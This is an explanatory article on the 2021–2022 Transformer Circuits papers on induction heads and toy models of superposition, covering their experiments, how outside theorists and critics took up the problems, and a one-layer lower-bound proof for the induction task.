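# Induction heads and toy models of superposition as starting points for outside interpretability theory

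## What did the 2021–2022 papers on induction heads and superposition show?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out, step by step, what a trained neural network computes. Training produces a large collection of numbers, the network's weights, but no explanation of what they do. Researchers compare their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

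Much of the field's vocabulary for language models comes from three papers that the AI company Anthropic published in an online series called Transformer Circuits. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed very small language models and found a mechanism for continuing repeated text, which they named the induction head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked that mechanism during the training of much larger models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can store more properties of its input than it has dimensions.

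### The residual stream and attention heads

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, outputs a score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

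The residual stream is a running vector that the model keeps for each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. After the last layer, another linear map (the unembedding) turns the vector into logits. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and whatever an early layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while an attention head often works with only 64 or 128, so different components can pass information through separate parts of the stream.

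Attention heads and MLP layers both write to the residual stream. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, while MLP layers, which are banks of neurons, act on each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of the 2021 paper because they had made little progress in understanding them. They call the omission a major weakness.

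Write xⱼ for the residual stream at position j. An attention head at position i computes

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) )

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The first line is the query-key part. The current position supplies a query, W_Q xᵢ, and each position up to and including the current one supplies a key, W_K xⱼ. The softmax function turns their dot products into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights determine how much the head attends to each position. The second line is the output-value part, which determines what the head takes from the positions it attends to and what it writes at the current one. The two parts use different matrices, so researchers can study them separately. When the attention weights are held fixed, the rest of the head is linear, so researchers can multiply the matrices to calculate how much attending to one token raises the logit of another.

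A transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, so at best it approximates bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". One layer of attention adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of copying, meaning they attended to an earlier token and made that same token more likely in places where it would plausibly fit. Skip-trigrams also produce errors, because one matrix determines which earlier token a head attends to and a separate one determines how that token changes the prediction. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

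A second layer allows composition, in which a head uses what a head in an earlier layer wrote into the residual stream. The earlier head's output can enter the later head's query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves and makes the pair behave like one "virtual" head. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered, the only substantial composition was K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. Their diagram of these measurements now carries a correction notice because a bug in their linear-algebra library introduced an error.

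### How an induction head continues a pattern

Anyone who noticed that the sequence "red cup blue hat red" had started to repeat would guess "cup" next, and a two-layer model can reach the same answer in two steps.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there into a separate part of the current position's residual stream. Position 2 then holds the token "cup" and a record that the previous token was "red". Position 3 holds "blue" with the record "cup", position 4 holds "hat" with the record "blue", and position 5 holds "red" with the record "hat".

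In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at position 5 from the current token, "red". It forms its keys from the records, not the tokens themselves. The head attends to position 2, which has the only record that matches "red". Its output-value part then copies the token there, raising the logit of "cup". Once "cup" has appeared at position 6, the same steps lead to "blue", and so on through the repetition. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

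The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens.

The researchers also checked the weights. In their notation, the head's attention score contains a term Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W. The query stays at its own position (Id), the key shifts by one token (A_prev), and the matrix W compares the two. For the head to match identical tokens, W should have mostly positive eigenvalues, since a positive eigenvalue marks a combination of tokens that the matrix maps to a positive multiple of itself. For the head to copy tokens, its output-value matrix should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. When they plotted all the heads by these two measures, every induction head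 fell in the extreme corner where both were positive. They treat this as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

A head in a one-layer model cannot look up which token preceded each earlier token, because no previous layer has recorded that information. Theorists have since proved that one layer is not enough for induction. Two-layer models can produce the same behavior in other ways. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a mechanism in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

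### From repeated text to in-context learning

In-context learning is improvement in a model's predictions from information in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Familiar demonstrations give a model a few worked examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, and let it continue. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, the in-context learning score, which is the difference between the average loss at the 500th token of a 512-token text and the average loss at the 50th. They report it in nats, the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An improvement of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high late in the text as early on.

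Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads carry out most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. In large models, these would have to include heads that work on approximate matches, predicting B after A when something similar to A was earlier followed by something similar to B. The team presented its evidence as preliminary and, for large models, indirect.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens, because identifying the mechanism from the weights becomes very hard once a model has MLP layers. The head must show prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and copying, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to. The paper scores prefix matching by repeating a string of 25 random tokens four times and measuring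 the share of attention that goes to the correct earlier tokens. Heads in real models form a continuum on such scores, with a clear group far above chance.

The study covers 34 transformers. Two series of small models range from one to six layers, one with attention only and the other with MLPs as well. The team saved 200 snapshots of each of these models over about 10 billion tokens of training. A full-scale series ranges from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 snapshots of each model. The rest are small models trained on a different dataset and models with an altered architecture.

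In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning developed abruptly. Olsson and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Before this window, loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump, the only place in training where it was not convex. The team described these changes collectively as a phase change. One-layer models showed none of them.

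On a passage from *Harry Potter*, models became much better after the window at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the text. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce both effects.

Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons for caution about the coincidence in timing. With 15 snapshots or fewer for each full-scale model, two changes can easily fall between the same pair of snapshots. Both changes could also have a common cause. Perhaps models first learn to compose layers at this point, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. A constant score after the window does not imply a constant mechanism, because as the loss at the 50th token keeps falling, a further reduction of 0.4 nats becomes harder to achieve. Scheduled changes in the training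 settings seemed an unlikely cause, although in the small models the gradual increase of the learning rate, which ended at 1.5 billion tokens, overlapped with the window.

To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture. An induction head needs keys that depend on the preceding token, and normally an earlier head must supply that information. Olsson and colleagues built it in directly. Each head received one extra trainable number α, and the key at position j became a mixture of two neighboring keys:

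new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here σ is a function that maps α to a fraction between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", even one layer can form an induction head. If induction heads cause the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and two-layer models should go through it sooner. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared smeared-key models with otherwise identical controls, and both predictions held. The experiment covered only one- and two-layer models. The paper concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, though larger models could also rely on other mechanisms.

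Their strongest evidence comes from removing one head at a time and measuring the effect. They first ran the model and recorded every attention pattern. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns imposed on all heads. This removes what the head contributes to later outputs but keeps its influence on where later heads attend, so deleting a previous-token head does not disable the induction head that depends on it. After more than 50,000 such ablations, they found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For most other heads, removal raised the in-context learning score, apparently because context then helped with tokens that the intact model could predict without it.

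Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because deleting a head can shift a neuron's inputs and break the neuron even if the head had no important role of its own. Olsson and colleagues did not run a full set of ablations on the full-scale models, since the compute required grows faster than the number of parameters.

For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples instead. It examines what else three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did besides passing the test on random tokens. One copied literal text. Another, given a sentence in English and French, attended to the words in those versions that matched what should come next in the German version. The third handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. On these problems, it placed about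 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category.

The last two arguments are inferences. A mechanism that finds earlier matches and copies what came next resembles a nearest-neighbor algorithm, which improves with more examples in context. It could plausibly work on abstract representations as well as literal tokens. The measurements also look alike across model sizes, which suggests the same mechanism is at work. But Olsson and colleagues noted that large models might also contain many other composed heads that form at the same time and together matter more than induction heads.

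They graded each argument themselves. The grades below concern the stronger claim, that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning.

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
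| Removing induction heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No grade |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help with context | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Measurements are continuous across sizes | No grade | No grade | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as strong and causal in small models, both attention-only and with MLPs, and as medium in large ones.

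"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports a puzzling finding: after the phase change, the in-context learning score was nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage over small ones appears within the first ten tokens of the text.

Two outside researchers contributed replications to the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealized versions. Making the previous-token head attend only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched on two tokens added another 10%. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioral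 test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families, and found likely induction heads in both.

### The toy model of superposition

The residual stream shows signs of the second problem. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons must pass information to later layers through it. A related difficulty is that only some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve in an image. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher cannot tell directly what such a neuron represents.

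"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature (a property of its input) as a direction in its activation space. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum of xᵢWᵢ over all features. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature also produces what looks like a faint activation of other features. This interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

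Others had suggested the idea before, and mathematicians had long studied the related problem of recovering a sparse vector from a few measurements, under the name compressed sensing. What was missing was an unambiguous demonstration in a neural network. In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Elhage and colleagues invented them. Their input x is a list of n numbers, each of which counts as one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

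h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a vector of trainable offsets called the bias, and column i of W is the direction that the network assigns to feature i. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In the simplest experiment, a network has two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features are always active, it stores the two most important on perpendicular axes and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops only the least important. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

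An antipodal pair shows why this works. Feature 1 points along +1 and feature 2 along −1 on the same axis. If only feature 1 is active, with value 0.7, the hidden number is 0.7. Reading feature 1 correctly gives 0.7. Reading feature 2 gives −0.7, which the ReLU correctly turns into 0. The scheme fails only when both features are active. With values 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the hidden number is 0.2, and the network outputs 0.2 and 0. At 80% sparsity, both features in a pair are active 4% of the time. In the pentagon, neighboring directions overlap positively, so some error gets past the ReLU even when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias removes most of this error.

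Without the ReLU none of this happens. For the purely linear version of the network, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of linear networks and arrived at a loss with two competing terms:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term, which "Toy Models of Superposition" calls the feature benefit, falls as the network represents more features. The second term, interference, penalizes any overlap, positive or negative. In a linear network the penalty always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the best solution keeps the m most important features and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, and with sparsity so high that at most one feature is usually active, the interference term for a feature of value 1 becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlap then adds nothing to this term, and with a negative bias, small positive overlaps can add nothing either.

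### Phases and polytopes

In this model, the network may ignore a feature, store it in superposition, or give it a dimension of its own. To find when each outcome occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension. They held the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often both features were active. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the others.

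"Toy Models of Superposition" compared the resulting map with the calculated losses of three candidate solutions: W = [1, 0], which drops the second feature; W = [0, 1], which drops the first; and the antipodal W = [1, −1], which keeps both. In a simplified version without the bias, dropping the second feature gives an expected loss of Ip/3 and dropping the first gives p/3, where p = 1 − S is the chance that a feature is active and I is the importance of the second feature. The antipodal solution makes errors only when both features are active, so its expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. This is lower than the loss from dropping the second feature when p is below 2I/(1 + I), and lower than the loss from dropping the first when p is below 2/(1 + I). If the features are equally important, the antipodal solution is best at every sparsity above zero. If one is a tenth as important as the other, it enters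 superposition only when features are active less than about 18% of the time.

The two losses cross at such a boundary, and the best weights jump from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, the physics term for transitions such as melting. They found this kind of boundary in both the trained networks and the calculation. A version with three features in two dimensions gave similar results.

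More structure emerged when they made all features equally important and equally sparse, with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. As sparsity rose, the average number of dimensions per stored feature did not fall smoothly. It lingered at 1 and then, over a wide range, at 1/2, which is the value for antipodal pairs. To look at individual features they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

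Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all features, including i itself, share its direction. For a member of an antipodal pair this gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The values for trained networks clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction belonged to a regular geometric shape.

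| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel each other will arrange themselves on a sphere. They match because, when features have equal importance and fixed lengths and the model has no bias, minimizing interference amounts to spreading points on a sphere. Less regular solutions split into parts in perpendicular subspaces, and features in different parts do not interfere with each other. For example, five points in three dimensions form a triangular bipyramid, which consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair. The networks gave 2/3 of a dimension to each feature in the triangle and 1/2 to each feature in the pair,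 rather than 3/5 to all five.

When features differ, the shapes distort and eventually give way to other arrangements. Elhage and colleagues started with a regular pentagon and made one feature rarer, and the other four moved toward it. Once it was active about 2.5 times less often than the rest, the best solution changed to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Features that tend to occur together were perpendicular if there was room and side by side otherwise. With even less room, the network merged them into one direction. Features that never occur together pointed in opposite directions. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one dimensionality to another.

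These networks have no neurons in the ordinary sense, since one can rotate the hidden space without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes individual neurons meaningful. With ten features and five neurons, frequently active features each got their own neuron. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, meaning they responded to several features. At intermediate sparsity, the network had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as real networks do. In two shorter investigations, they found that a small network can compute absolute values of features in superposition, and that vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs with small, deliberately harmful changes) rises with superposition.

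Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure about the training dynamics and the geometry, which they found almost "too elegant to be true" and thought was probably at least partly specific to the toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced core experiments. The Redwood group found that the phase diagram changes considerably with the choice of activation function. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension without the bias, and found another phase in which both features are important and often active, and the network represents them in the same direction and cannot distinguish them.

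The paper closes with a list of open questions, which fall into a few groups.

- **Detection and measurement.** Is there a statistical test for superposition? What are the most principled definitions of superposition and polysemanticity? If only some of a model's neurons are interpretable, how much of the model does one understand?
- **Realism.** Do the toy models capture what matters about real networks, and how could anyone tell? Can researchers estimate how importance and sparsity vary across the features of a real model? Does superposition disappear, persist or grow as models get larger?
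- **Capacity.** How many features should one expect a network to store? Compressed sensing supplies an upper limit, under which the number of features is proportional to the number of dimensions and rises steeply with sparsity, but Elhage and colleagues wanted tighter bounds. Does the phase change correspond to the known phase changes in compressed sensing? Can a network pack features more efficiently when they are not independent?
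- **Theory.** Does any model of superposition have a general closed-form solution? Which computations can a network perform on features in superposition? Can networks make effective use of nonlinear representations? How does superposition relate to "non-robust" features, the useful but fragile patterns that adversarial examples exploit?
- **Control.** Can training keep features out of superposition? For practical purposes, this seemed to them the most important question of all.

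## Why did outside researchers take up these two problems?

Anthropic published the three papers on its own website rather than in a journal. Within a few years, complexity theorists and physicists were working on the two problems, and independent researchers were running variations on their own computers. Researchers took up the problems partly because they are small and precise and need little computing power. Problem lists, tutorials and mentoring programs also steered newcomers toward them.

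### Small models and published comments

The toy model of superposition is small enough to train on any laptop. A version that compresses 20 features into 10 dimensions has 220 trainable numbers (200 weights and 20 biases), according to *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explainer on a discussion forum. The explainer is groundwork for a variation of the model that tests whether features that never matter at the same time are more likely to share directions.

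Elhage and colleagues released one notebook that reproduces some of their main diagrams and another for the theoretical phase diagrams. The researchers who replicated the work before publication instead wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. They could do this because two equations and a loss function define the whole model.

The induction task is just as easy to state. The model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Theorists can treat this as a mathematical function and ask what size of network can compute it without training a model, while experimenters can test any public language model on repeated random tokens.

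The papers also gave outsiders somewhere to publish. Following an experiment at *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, the teams invited researchers elsewhere to comment and printed the comments below the text. Some of these comments contain new mathematics. To solve the case of two features in one dimension exactly, Tom McGrath represented inactive features as spikes of probability at zero, which splits the expected loss into separate integrals for one active feature and for two. The ReLU then disappears if one integrates only over the region where its input is positive:

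∫_D ReLU(f(x)) dx = ∫_{D ∩ f(x)>0} f(x) dx

Without the ReLU, McGrath could solve the integrals and plot the loss for every choice of weights. The best weights sometimes differed from the idealized solutions the Anthropic team had compared. In part of the phase diagram, the best weights changed gradually with sparsity, which explains a blurry region in the team's plot. In some settings, the loss had two separate minima. If this is also true of larger models, the sudden drops in loss during training could be jumps from one minimum to another.

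Fred Zhang, a PhD student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, explained a pattern that the team had only observed. When features pack efficiently, their dimensionalities Dᵢ add up to the number of hidden dimensions. Zhang connected this to the leverage score, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra that measures how much one row contributes to a matrix:

τᵢ = max over unit vectors x of (Wᵢ · x)² / Σⱼ (Wⱼ · x)²

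Leverage scores add up to the rank of the matrix, which here is normally the number of hidden dimensions. If the feature vectors are spread so evenly that the denominator is the same in every direction, the maximum occurs when x points along Wᵢ, and τᵢ equals Dᵢ. In the pentagon, for example, each of the five features has 2/5 of a dimension, for a total of two dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues had also approached theorists. They thank Piotr Indyk, a computer scientist known for work on compressed sensing, for advice on how the results might connect to his field, and their appendix applies a lower bound from a paper he co-wrote. For physicists, the paper offered phase diagrams, the Thomson problem and a comparison with the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a plane behave as if they carried fractions of a charge.

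### Problem lists, tutorials and mentoring

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper who had since left Anthropic, did much to bring in newcomers. His *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divided the field into projects that a beginner could start on. Its post on superposition lists dozens of them, graded by difficulty from A to D. It links to a spreadsheet where people can leave contact details and look for collaborators. Readers could also load 12 small language models, with one to four layers, through TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting a transformer's internal activity.

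The difficulty grades may have shaped what people worked on. Most of the A problems, the easiest ones, change a detail of the toy model, such as making every active feature exactly 1. Looking for the toy model's geometric shapes in a real language model is graded C to D. Someone who began with the easiest projects would mostly produce variations on the original setup. Nanda advised studying real language models first, because choosing a good toy model is harder than analyzing one. *200 COP in MI* reports that several toy-model projects had failed because they left out a key part of the real problem. Nanda had made this kind of mistake too, putting the ReLU on the hidden layer instead of the output. The network learned a large positive bias that kept the ReLUs permanently on, so they had no effect.

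Nanda also recorded a video, *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, for people who had not read the paper. He described his talk to newcomers, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, as partly an advertisement for the problem list. Researchers also entered the field through mentoring programs. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which began in 2021, as a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. One of the researchers who replicated the toy-model results was a MATS scholar.

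### Who took up which problem

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation or communication a problem requires, worked on both induction heads and superposition. They asked how many layers the induction task needs, how many features a layer can store, and how many neurons it takes to compute with features in superposition.

Statistical physicists were drawn to sudden changes and to simple laws that emerge from many interacting parts. They built solvable models of how induction heads form, and used superposition to explain why loss falls smoothly as networks get wider. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that relates a model's behavior to the shape of its loss near the best solutions. Researchers in this field wanted a network whose solutions they could list and compare, and they found one in the toy model, whose solutions form polygons.

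Independent researchers and people posting on forums changed the setup, for example by asking whether attention heads can also be in superposition. Adam Jermyn, a former astrophysicist, and two colleagues found a way to train toy models so that each neuron responds to only one feature.

Machine-learning academics also studied the problems. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), published at a leading machine-learning conference, started from the observation that little was known about how varied induction heads are or how they emerge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, had contributors from Google DeepMind, MIT, King's College London and several independent groups, as well as Anthropic.

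### What was already known before 2021

Much of the superposition problem is older than its current name. In the 1980s, neural-network researchers studied distributed representations, in which many units together represent a concept. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published an influential method of sparse coding, which looks for directions such that adding a few of them together reproduces each data point. Applying this method to a network's activations amounts to searching for features in superposition. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders directly to Olshausen and Field's work. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) also calls the underlying method standard.

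Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had already used the word "superposition" in 2016 to describe the vectors of words with several meanings, such as "bank". They proposed that each such vector is roughly a weighted sum of separate vectors for the word's meanings.

Compressed sensing had already established how many measurements one needs to recover a sparse list of numbers. In its usual setting, the recovery algorithm can use any amount of computation, while the toy network has only one linear map and a ReLU. The network also learns its own measurements and may give up on some features to store others better. The earlier theory therefore did not cover which features a trained network keeps, or when it is worth letting two of them share a dimension. The phase diagram and the polytopes address those questions, and they are the paper's most original part.

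The induction task resembles pointer chasing, a problem complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s. Two players each hold a table that assigns each number from 1 to n a number in the same range. They start with 1, look it up in the first table, look up the result in the second, and continue alternating for k steps. If the holder of the first table speaks first, k messages of about log n bits each are enough. For fixed k, if the players can send only k − 1 messages, the total number of bits they must exchange is roughly proportional to n. In k-hop induction, each answer also becomes the next thing to look up, so theorists already had proof techniques to draw on.

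Researchers in natural language processing had also described attention heads with predictable behavior, such as heads that follow grammatical relations. Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize how mechanistic interpretability treats earlier work, but they credit the induction-head papers with going further by explaining how pairs of heads interact. Linking that mechanism to a sudden change in training was also new.

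### The critics' case

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made two objections in *EIS V*, the fifth part of a 2023 series called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. One was that AI safety researchers had renamed an existing problem. Since at least 2012, machine-learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations, in which separate properties of the input are mixed across neurons. Casper considers this the same problem that AI safety researchers later studied under the names polysemanticity and superposition. He argues that the new terms divided researchers into groups that did not read each other's work, and that much of the newer work was less original than it seemed.

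Casper acknowledges that the 2022 toy-models paper discusses earlier work much more thoroughly than its predecessors did. In it, Elhage and colleagues say that disentanglement research often assumes a small number of important factors and tries to give each its own dimension, whereas superposition concerns a very large number of rare features. The criticism therefore applies more to the general idea of mixed representations than to the question of how many features fit.

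Casper also objects to toy problems. To explain a network mechanistically, a researcher proposes an algorithm that it might be running and then tests the proposal. Casper considers proposing the algorithm the hard step, because it resembles program synthesis (automatically writing a program from a description of what it should do), which scales poorly to large problems. A person can easily guess the algorithm for a toy task. But engineers use neural networks precisely for tasks where nobody can write the program by hand, so success on toy tasks may reveal little about the cases that matter.

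A commenter on *EIS V* replied that toy problems have often led to useful theories in science, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can prove useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper found this plausible but vague, and answered that toy work should eventually produce competitive engineering tools, but that after six years there was no clear trend in that direction. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Casper agreed that engineers benefit from basic research, even if indirectly.

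The objection is strongest against the hope that studying induction heads will teach researchers to decode much more complicated mechanisms, and it matters less for much of the outside theory. A complexity theorist who asks how many layers induction requires already knows the algorithm and wants to know what resources a transformer needs to run it. Whether the answer applies to real language models is a separate question, and one that also concerned Nanda. *200 COP in MI* calls toy models and conceptual frameworks "completely useless" if researchers learn nothing from them about real models.

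Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the culture of mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah, who later led Anthropic's interpretability work, coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the field from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. When Olah and others turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had been pursuing similar goals for years and had held a popular annual workshop since 2018. The newcomers mostly shared their results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Popular guides for beginners often start the field's history in 2021 or 2022.

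One result was misplaced credit. A well-known guide attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, although others had applied it to neural networks in 2020. This technique replaces part of a network's internal activity to see how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that Anthropic's work tends to set the agenda. After its researchers reported promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, many follow-up papers appeared, even though NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse representations.

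Defenders of the mechanistic approach replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Relations have since improved. Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which treats much of the earlier research as part of the field's history. Still, the survey uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

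Relying on a few examples is the more lasting problem, because theorists who start from the toy model usually inherit its assumptions that features are sparse, independent and represented as directions. If real networks violate those assumptions, many separate results could fail at once, even if their proofs are sound.

### Four tests of a productive line

These criticisms suggest four ways to tell whether a line of follow-on research produced new knowledge or mainly elaborated the original framing.

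1. It proved or found something that the original papers did not imply. Repeating the toy experiment with a different activation function does not count if the result is what the original analysis would predict.
2. Researchers checked its predictions on trained language models. A model trained only on synthetic data does not meet this test, even if it is a transformer.
3. People outside the line used it, for example to design an architecture, build a tool or prove a result about something else. Citations in an introduction are not enough.
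4. It corrected the original claims, by showing that one was false, held only under narrower conditions or had a different explanation. McGrath's calculation did this on a small scale when it revealed a phase that the Anthropic team had missed.

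## Why does the induction task need two layers of attention?

In the circuit that Elhage and colleagues found, the second layer depends on information stored by the first. That circuit alone doesn't rule out a one-layer solution, but complexity theorists have shown, in a proof of about a page, that a single layer cannot solve the task, at least for long sequences, unless the layer is very large.

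The induction task takes a sequence of tokens σ₁, …, σₙ and asks for an output τᵢ at every position:

τᵢ = σⱼ₊₁, where j is the largest position before i with σⱼ = σᵢ

If the token σᵢ has not occurred before, the output is a blank symbol, ⊥. The definition uses only the latest occurrence, whereas induction heads in real models usually spread their attention over all earlier occurrences.

### The lower bound for one layer

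Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the question into a communication problem called INDEX. Alice holds r bits, f₁ to f_r. Bob holds a number i* between 1 and r and wants to know the bit f_{i*}. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing i*.

Her message must contain at least r bits. If it were shorter, there would be fewer possible messages than bit strings, so two different strings would share the same message. Bob would then give the wrong answer for one of them at any place where they differ.

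Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task for the three symbols 0, 1 and ?. Alice and Bob can use it to solve INDEX. Together they describe a sequence of n = 2r + 1 tokens:

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_r f_r ?

Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob sets e_{i*} to ? and every other e to 0. The last token is always ?, and its only earlier occurrence is directly before f_{i*}, so the correct output at the last position is the bit Bob wants.

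For example, let Alice hold the bits (1, 0, 1) and let Bob hold the number 2. Bob's tokens are 0, ?, 0, and the sequence is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The final ? occurred earlier at position 3, and the next token is 0. This is correct because Alice's second bit is 0.

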